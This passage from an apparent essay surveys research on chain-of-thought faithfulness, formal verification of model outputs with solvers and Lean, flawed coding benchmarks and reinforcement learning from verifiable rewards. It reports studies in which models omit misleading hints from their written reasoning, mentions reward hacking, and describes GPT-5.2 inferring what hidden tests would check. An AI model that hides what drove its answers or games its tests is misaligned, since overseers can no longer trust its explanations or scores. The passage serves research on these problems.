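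score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning the change shifts the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point. By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the earlier figures were wrong and the check was correct, but the model did not use it. Kempt and Lavie's case for simulated reasoning relies on models using their own text to correct themselves, which the model only appeared to do in this example.

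The test probably overstates how many steps are useless. Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer immediately after the altered step, so they miss its influence on what the model would have written next. Early in a long solution, a model may be unable to answer correctly with or without the step, in which case even an essential step would score near zero. A step that chooses a method may also contain no important numbers to change.

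They have better evidence from deleting steps. When they removed the lowest-scoring half from Nemotron's chains and asked for the answer again, accuracy barely fell, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. So a reader can't assume that every step matters, but some clearly do. (The remaining half might not have existed without the deleted half, since the model wrote each step after reading the ones before.)

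### Harder problems and greater dependence

Whether a model needs its written steps depends a good deal on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a chain of thought, they used a classifier to predict the model's final answer from its activations. They also cut the chain short there and made the model answer. They then gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

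On MMLU, the first two methods often gave the final answer almost from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 was over 90% confident before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its confidence did not change.

On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the accuracy of the classifier and of Gemini rose along the chain. A difference of zero would mean that the activations and the text approached the answer at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

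A classifier can detect information that a model isn't using, but here the forced answers gave much the same result. The two tests differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. However, Boppana and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. The answer usually became decodable later in the smaller models' chains, and the questions were presumably harder for those models.

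One of their examples shows a written step affecting the answer. R1 was asked what a line of Python would print, and at first it favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, noted the difference, and changed its answer. Its activations shifted at about the same time. This is close to what Nwadike and colleagues mean by reasoning, in which intermediate results determine what comes next, whereas the recital about "New World Order" is not.

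Written reasoning also tends to affect accuracy more on harder problems. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences like the one in its title, at increasing levels of complexity. On hard questions about the most complex plausible sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 58.8% when it could write out its reasoning. *DyCon* (2026) reports that cutting the reasoning short does much less harm on simple school mathematics than on hard problems. However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

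### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

An answer can depend on the written steps and also on something the steps never mention. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or file data that listed the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

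Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So the low figures for Claude and R1 don't hold for all reasoning models. The results also depend on how researchers judge whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

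Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. No short text can list everything that influenced a network with billions of weights, and in some models, more than half of the chains that fail the hint test count as faithful by other measures. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it won't reassure somebody who wanted to know about the hint. Most people would consider an explanation that leaves out such an important influence misleading as well as incomplete.

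METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues that took some working out. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email. A donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and one colleague mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer is 15.

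METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models, including Claude Opus 4, needed to write out steps to use the clue. A model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of them. That is strong evidence that models reveal their working when they need it to reach the answer. But METR counted a chain as faithful if it met either condition, so a chain could pass by containing the whole calculation, even if it attributed the calculation to a dream. When METR counted only chains that admitted using the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

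These tests all add something to the prompt that the model may leave out of its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful chains of thought on ordinary prompts, though at a fairly low rate.

### Reading the steps as a check

Outside mathematics, readers can rarely check an answer line by line as they would a proof. A doctor may agree with every step a model writes towards a diagnosis, but that doesn't show that the model reached it by weighing the symptoms it lists. It may have taken a colleague's guess from the patient's notes, as the models in the hint tests took the professor's opinion, and then written steps to support it.

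Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning steps don't produce its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of a sample of papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model's decisions interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

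OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private, according to Quanta Magazine. Users of these leading commercial models therefore have even less evidence of whether the written steps produce the answer. A published summary may omit the original's reference to a hint, or turn a string of false starts into an orderly argument.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) provides some evidence of how much a text meant for users can leave out. It compares chains of thought with final answers in 10,506 cases where open models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of the cases, the answer didn't reveal the hint's influence, and in 11.8% of all cases, neither text mentioned it. The proportions may differ for summaries of the chain of thought, but a summary can't be relied on to restore what the chain omitted.

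The public has only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind OpenAI's proof about unit distances. Mathematicians can check the proof, but nobody outside OpenAI can cut the original chain short, or change a number in it, to see whether the model would still have reached the same result.

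## What a tool check proves and what it leaves unchecked

A tool can check what a model has written without any access to how the model came to write it. What the check guarantees depends on what the tool receives. Consider a short argument:

- Every editor who signed the letter resigned.
- Dana is an editor, and Dana resigned.
- Therefore, Dana signed the letter.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Dana may have resigned for some other reason, such as a better job. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of the converse. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 made it. The premises were that an international student with an F1 visa must apply for a permit to work in the United States, and that Mike, an international student, needs to apply for one. GPT-4 wrote that Mike clearly had an F1 visa, but under these premises students with other visas might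 need a permit too.

### Running a program

A model can write a program and leave the calculation to an interpreter. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The prompt contained a few school mathematics problems with solutions written in Python. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies to get the cost of the bagels, and subtracts that from $23. Codex then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and Python ran it.

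On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, this raised Codex's accuracy from 65.6% with a chain of thought to 72.0%. The difference was much larger when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 23.1% with a chain of thought and 61.2% with a program. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the chain of thought was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so Codex had used the same method but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

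The interpreter guarantees that the result is what the program computes, but not that the program answers the question. Nearly 39% of the problems with large numbers still came out wrong, and Python's arithmetic is unlikely to have been the reason. In another task, Codex had to count the vegetables in a list that also contained chairs and fridges. Codex selected the vegetables, and Python added up the numbers. If Codex had left out the cabbage, Python would have returned the wrong total without an error message.

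To check the argument about Dana, a model could write a program that tries all eight combinations of whether Dana is an editor, signed and resigned. Two of these fit the premises. Dana is an editor who resigned in both, but signed in only one. The program would print the case where Dana didn't sign as a counterexample, which is enough to refute the argument. If a program finds no counterexample, we have to ask whether it tried every case that matters. A program that tries a thousand numbers, for instance, may miss an exception at the next one.

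### Asking a solver

A logic solver can cover all the cases at once, but it needs the argument in a formal language. The premises about Dana become:

∀x (Editor(x) ∧ Signed(x) → Resigned(x))

Editor(Dana) ∧ Resigned(Dana)

The first line means that, for any x, if x is an editor and x signed, then x resigned. As with the argument about Socrates, we add the denial of the conclusion, ¬Signed(Dana). Z3 would return "sat", along with a situation that makes all the lines true, in which Dana is an editor who resigned but did not sign. This situation, called a countermodel, shows that the argument is invalid. If we add Signed(Dana) instead, the lines can also be true together, so the premises don't determine whether Dana signed.

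Two systems from 2023 automated this procedure. One of them, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), used a model to translate each problem into formulas, sent these to a solver, and translated the result back into English. When a formula didn't run, the system used the model's chain of thought instead. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 68% to 80% on ProofWriter, a set of artificial puzzles, and from 35% to 43% on questions from the American law school admission test. On PrOntoQA, another artificial set, accuracy fell from 99% to 83%.

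LINC used a similar method, but had the model produce ten translations and took the most common verdict. With GPT-4 it reached 98.3% on ProofWriter. On FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English, it scored 72.5%, slightly below GPT-4's 75.3% with a chain of thought. When LINC returned "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. However, it more often returned "uncertain" when the premises settled the question.

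Many of those failures came from information lost in translating the problems into formulas. One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book "Walden". The solver could not derive the obvious conclusion, that Harry gained knowledge, because GPT-4's formulas didn't state that Harry is a person. They left this out because the English did too.

Information can also creep in. Suppose a model translates the first premise about Dana as:

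∀x (Editor(x) → (Signed(x) ↔ Resigned(x)))

This means an editor signed if and only if that editor resigned. Z3 would now return "unsat" when we add that Dana did not sign, so the argument from these premises is valid.

| First premise in the solver | Can Dana have resigned without signing? | Verdict on "Dana signed" |
|---|---|---|
| Every editor who signed resigned | Yes | Does not follow |
| An editor signed if and only if that editor resigned | No | Follows |

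Both verdicts are correct for the formulas that Z3 received. The solver would have caught the converse mistake in the inference, but the model made it in the translation. A user who sees only "Dana signed (verified)" might trust the conclusion more than if no tool had been used.

### Proving it in Lean

A proof assistant needs a proof as well as a statement. With the correct premises, there is no proof that Dana signed, so Lean would reject every attempt. But a rejection doesn't show that the argument is invalid, because Lean also rejects faulty proofs of true theorems. To show invalidity, a model would have to state a different theorem, that the premises can hold when Dana hasn't signed, and prove it with the countermodel. With the "if and only if" premise, the original theorem has a very short proof, because the premise, read from right to left, implies that if Dana resigned, she signed.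 Lean would accept this proof, and again the checker would not be at fault.

Language models have become very good at finding proofs for statements that are already formal. According to *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026), a system by Xin and co-authors reached 95.08% in 2025 on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Lean certifying every accepted step. But some of the formal statements in miniF2F are weaker than the original English problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes statements that omit part of the problem, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the original covers all real numbers. A proof of such a statement is valid but doesn't solve the original problem. The paper therefore also measures "effective accuracy", which requires a system to formalise the problem before proving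 it.

### What a faithful translation leaves open

Suppose instead that only editors who had signed the letter resigned. The argument about Dana would then be valid, but its conclusion could still be false if the newspaper that reported Dana's resignation had confused Dana with someone else. A solver would not detect that mistake, because it takes the premises as given.

The solver will even accept premises that contradict each other. If a user adds that no editor resigned, no situation fits all the premises, and the solver will certify both that Dana signed and that Dana didn't. One can catch this by first running the solver on the premises alone. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks of this kind for Lean problems, which look for counterexamples and for statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. For many of the defects in those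 problems, only somebody who understands what the statement was supposed to mean can find them. A consistency check also can't detect a false premise that is consistent with the others, such as a mistaken report.

A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program is meant to remove resigned editors from a mailing list. If the specification requires only that no resigned editor remains on the list, a program that deletes every name will satisfy it. A verifier could prove this program correct even though it also removes the editors who stayed.

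*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes using AI agents to help verify software. The agents translate the program and its documentation into a formal language and suggest proof steps, and a verifier checks every step. Even unreliable agents can't make the verifier accept a bad proof. But they might translate the program incorrectly or misdescribe the libraries it depends on, and the method doesn't formally check all of this, so the paper calls the result formal reasoning about a program, not end-to-end verification.

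Finally, a model may never send its conclusion to the tool. It could use Z3 to confirm that the premises about Dana are consistent, then write that Dana signed and that the letter caused the resignation. The user would see that the model had called a solver, but the solver would have checked neither claim.

A system can be designed to use formal rules without checking the finished answer against them. Amazon's "Automated Reasoning checks" translate written policies into formal rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, makes similar rules from financial requirements but puts them in the model's prompt as guidance instead of applying them to the finished answer. The rules may well improve the answers, but they provide no guarantee, because the model can misapply a formal rule just as it can misapply one in English.

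### How often formalisation goes wrong

To measure translation errors, researchers usually compare a model's formula with a reference formula, but many of the references are wrong. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. GPT-4 generated MALLS, and people had supposedly checked its test portion. The reviewers found mistakes in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. A quarter of the FOLIO entries are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence made the whole story count as incorrect.

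They then scored three models against the original formulas and against corrected ones. The models received the vocabulary they had to use, so they only had to get the logical structure right:

| Correct translations | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
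| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Gemma 4, a fairly small model from 2026, made far fewer mistakes than the original references suggested, but still got about a quarter of the FOLIO entries wrong. Some of these sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, and a single reference formula captures only one of these meanings. On unambiguous entries, Gemma's accuracy was 82.7% for FOLIO and 93.9% for MALLS. Earlier estimates of GPT-4's accuracy ranged from about 52% to 80%, which *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) attributes to flaws in how those studies measured it.

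Errors accumulate when an argument has several premises. If a model translates each sentence correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will translate all six sentences of a story correctly only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Even at 95% per sentence, it would make a mistake in about one story in four. Some mistakes won't affect the verdict, because the conclusion may not depend on the mistranslated sentence, but the solver's output doesn't show which ones matter.

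Formalising mathematics in Lean raises the same problem. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent with access to Lean translated 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two language-model judges agreed that the translation was faithful in only 57.7% of cases. People reviewed the 29.5% that Lean had accepted but the judges had not agreed were faithful, and confirmed real errors in most of them, amounting to 23.8% of all the translations. Over a quarter of the translations Lean accepted therefore meant something different from the original. Other systems did much better. For two of them, the reviewers found only four real errors among the 54 statements that the judges had rejected.

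Error messages from the tool mostly help a model write formulas that run. In *Beyond Compilation*, Lean's feedback was the main reason more of the agent's statements compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning. Pan and colleagues found something similar in 2023. At first, 32.6% of GPT-4's translations of the law school questions ran. After GPT-4 revised them using the solver's error messages, 39.8% ran, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. The "if and only if" translation of the premise about Dana would produce no error message.

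A faithful translation may also need an assumption that the English leaves out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. Translated word for word, the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no values. Mathematicians take for granted that the set isn't empty, much as readers take for granted that Harry is a person. In a pilot study, 19% of a leading system's formalisations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original.

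### Checking the translation

A solver receives only formulas, so something else has to compare them with the English, and the obvious choice is another language model. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives a model a checklist that includes whether the translation preserves the direction of each "if" and "if and only if", which was the error in the Dana example. But a model that checks translations may miss the same errors as the one that wrote them, and accuracy varies widely. The judges in *Beyond Compilation* agreed with a majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time and rarely accepted an unfaithful statement. In a different experiment, a much smaller Qwen model accepted about half of the incorrect translations of long sentences.

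Clark and Katz (2026) ran that experiment in *FOL-Proof*, replacing the judge with a grammar of English written by linguists. Their program uses the grammar to work out the possible readings of a sentence, turns them into formulas, and uses Z3 to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The program rejects the formula if it has examined every reading it can handle and found no match. If it can't finish the analysis, it gives no verdict. If it can parse the sentence, it should reject the "if and only if" version of the premise about Dana, because no reading of "every editor who signed the letter resigned" is equivalent to it.

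Clark and Katz used this to filter the input to a reasoning program, which answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in a similar set called RuleTaker. Without the filter, the best single translator on each set led to correct answers in 87% to 99% of the cases it could handle.

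These are still artificial puzzles with simple sentences, and the researchers had to adapt the system to the conventions of each set. The grammar also allows readings that few speakers would intend. In five cases the system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of a sentence of the form "some A is not P", which would mislead most readers.

### Many guesses and an imperfect checker

Checking is most powerful when a model can make many attempts. Suppose that only 1% of its attempts at a problem are right and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts is right is:

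1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With a sound verifier, a model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can therefore solve the problem more often than not, and every answer the verifier accepts is right. This is the strength of arrangements like Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo. In the remaining 37% of cases the user gets no answer, which is inconvenient but not misleading.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. For a single attempt, the probability that it is right and accepted is 0.01, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is:

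0.0099 / (0.01 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.50

So about half of the answers this verifier accepts are wrong, even though it rejects 99% of wrong answers. If only one attempt in a thousand were right, about 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A verifier that seems excellent on easy problems may be almost useless on hard ones, because far more of the attempts are wrong.

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but the first answer it accepts is just as likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit in programming problems where short tests decided which programs to accept. Weaker models had more wrong programs accepted, so no number of attempts let them match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When the researchers penalised accepted wrong programs, the best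 number of attempts was often below ten.

The 63% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, which is optimistic when they all come from the same model. If the model misunderstands the question in the same way each time, all 100 attempts will be wrong. LINC's vote among ten translations has the same weakness. It corrects occasional slips, but if the model usually translates the premise about Dana as "if and only if", the wrong formula will win the vote.

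### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Software tests are among the most widely used verifiers, but they sometimes pass incorrect code and fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Expert engineers reviewed the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

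OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and they concluded that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required unnecessary implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem was to repair a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three separate faults.

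The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and a faulty test is one reason a good model would keep failing. If every other problem were fine, the 82 or so flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. They still matter a lot when developers compare the best models, because these models already solve most of the rest. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems too.

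Passing the SWE-bench tests doesn't prove that a change is correct either. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some changes passed all the developers' tests but were still incorrect. Of those that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because the model had also changed something it didn't need to.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to strengthen the tests. It adds tests for parts of the code that the existing ones never run, then creates plausible but wrong solutions and writes tests to catch them. It assumes that any correct solution passes the original tests, but OpenAI's audit shows that many of them reject some correct solutions. Adding more tests can reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, but those correct solutions will still fail.

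### Answers, arguments and processes

Suppose we ask a model whether it follows that Dana signed, and it correctly answers "no" but gives the explanation that Dana can't have signed because people who are about to leave don't sign letters. That argument is bad because nothing in the premises supports it. A tool that compares only the final "no" with the right answer will pass the response whether the explanation is good or bad.

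The same thing happens in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of final answers with human marking of whole solutions. The human markers rejected some solutions that had passed the automatic check. The gap persisted however many solutions the models generated, and it was larger on harder problems. A correct final answer was therefore weaker evidence of a correct solution on the harder problems, which are a better test of a model's ability.

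A proof assistant checks the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. If a model proves in Lean that Dana could have resigned without signing, every step of that proof follows from the premises. Lean does not check any English explanation the model writes beside the proof, and that explanation may describe a different argument.

Neither kind of check shows how the model produced its answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the information that a version of the software from around that time had introduced this parameter, and that hidden tests would probably check the new behaviour. The solution passed because it did what the tests required, and the same code would have passed if a programmer who had never heard of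 that version had written it. OpenAI learned of this recall only because it appeared in the chain of thought, which can omit things that influenced the answer.

When a tool takes over part of the process, we know how that part was done. In Logic-LM, a solver derives the answer from the formulas by fixed rules, so Pan and colleagues call the reasoning faithful as long as the translation is correct. But this is a fact about the solver. For Kambhampati, it is a reason to leave deduction to a tool, and it would be odd to credit the model with deductions that Z3 carried out. The model contributed the translation. When it translates a difficult sentence correctly, it has to work out what follows from what in English, at least well enough to choose between "if" and "if and only if", and we can't learn from the solver's verdict how it does that.

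### Questions without an adequate verifier

Most everyday questions don't come with complete premises and a definite specification. Olausson and colleagues expect formalisation to be harder for longer passages, because readers have to infer much that the text doesn't state, and one mistake can spoil the result. Pan and colleagues say that some problems are hard to express in first-order logic, the "for all x" language used for the premises about Dana, and that reasoning with common sense or uncertainty needs other methods.

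A validity check doesn't measure how probable a conclusion is. Suppose eight of 20 editors signed and all eight resigned, along with three of the other 12. Dana is then one of 11 editors who resigned, and eight of those 11 signed, so without other information, the probability that Dana signed is about 73%. Z3's result that the conclusion doesn't follow is still correct, but it doesn't mean there is no reason to believe the conclusion. A program could check the arithmetic if somebody knew these numbers. Usually nobody does, so a model that writes "Dana probably signed" is relying on an estimate that no tool can confirm.

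Other questions about Dana are harder still. To find out why Dana resigned, we would have to compare several explanations, and nobody may have thought of the right one. Whether the letter was unfair to the newspaper's owner depends on what counts as unfair, and whether Dana should have resigned depends on how much weight to give to loyalty, income and principle. Some arguments about these questions are better than others, and a tool could find contradictions in some of them, but no specification would settle the questions for everybody. We can check a prediction that the newspaper will recover, but only after the decision that depended on it.

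For many practical questions, a tool can check only part of the answer. Someone choosing a flat can ask a model for a recommendation and have a program check that the rent fits the budget and that the journey to work takes less than 40 minutes. In the same paragraph, the model may state just as confidently that the neighbourhood is friendly and that the tenant will be happy there, which the program can't check. If the model says it has checked its recommendation, the user needs to know which claims it sent to the program.

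## What training on checked answers changes

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The program needs only the right answer to a mathematics problem, or a set of tests for a piece of code, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

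### One update with four answers

Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms, and the model makes four attempts. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 1/4, and 0 otherwise. A common training method called GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

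Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation. With two right answers out of four, both r̄ and σ are 0.5:

| Attempt | Method | Final answer | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Strikes out the 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Divides by 16 but makes a slip | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
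| 4 | Subtracts 15 from both numbers | 1/49 | 0 | −1 |

The software then changes the weights to make the first two attempts more probable and the other two less probable. If only one attempt had been right, its relative reward would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been wrong, every relative reward would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

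The 2021 stochastic-parrot account described models trained to predict text. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the wrong answer 1/3 would receive a reward of −1 even if it were the most common answer in the training text. A reasoning model's weights therefore depend partly on which answers are correct, and a description that covers only how words tend to follow one another omits this.

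The second attempt got full marks for a method that makes no sense, because the checker tested only the final answer, 1/4. With 13/39, striking out the 3s gives 1/9 instead of 1/3, so the same trick would get a negative relative reward if another attempt in the group succeeded. Training on many fractions should therefore favour the real method, even though nobody checks the steps. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) makes a more general argument that methods that rule out many wrong answers at each step succeed more often and so get more of the credit.

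Training on checked answers discourages bad steps only when they lead to wrong answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether another model could tell from the written steps which answer they supported, and whether the answer depended on those steps. It concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to ensure either. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might encourage faithful chains of thought, but the chances were "not very high".

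Developers can also reward the reasoning steps if they have a way to check them. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this with small models and artificial problems. Rewarding the steps improved accuracy and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without properly doing the task.

### Base models with many attempts

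A model in this kind of training learns only from its own attempts, so it may gain new abilities or just use the ones it already had more often. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models, the ones that RLVR starts from, many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For example, a base model that succeeds 5% of the time on each of ten problems has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99% if its attempts are independent. If after training it succeeds 80% of the time on six of the problems and never on the other four, its pass@1 rises to 48% but its pass@100 falls to 60%.

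Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't.

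With so many attempts, some successes might be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass several tests.

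They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what a trained model can do, but found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised that limit.

Whether the base model already had the ability depends partly on what we mean by ability. We wouldn't normally say that a pupil can solve a problem if she gets it right once in 200 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right. If a sound verifier can pick out the right attempt, 200 attempts might be enough. Without a verifier, the improvement a user would notice is the one at pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

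The result also poses a problem for the parrot account. If training on checked answers only brings out solutions that the base model could already write, then it learned to write them before that training, mostly by predicting text.

### Longer training and harder problems

One reply came from ProRL, a project at NVIDIA that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. Its researchers argued that RLVR can greatly extend a model's abilities in areas that its earlier training covered poorly. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving ProRL's models and their base model up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

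The results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues also report that the base model scored 93.3% on the 2024 AIME with 8,192 attempts, against 83.3% for ProRL, but this is poor evidence because random guessing would score nearly 100% with that many attempts.

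Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two sides were testing problems of different difficulty. They trained small models from scratch on word problems that needed between two and ten arithmetic operations. RLVR on problems in the same range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20. They counted a solution only if all its steps were correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains.

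This makes sense because, with relative rewards, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails and little that is new from one it nearly always solves. Cai and colleagues tried to get round the first difficulty by finding problems slightly too hard for a model and training it on a few solutions from a stronger model before applying RLVR. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. However, the stronger model may have supplied the new ideas, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover them through RLVR alone.

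### What the trained model does differently

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the trained model's higher accuracy. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions. These substitutions raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

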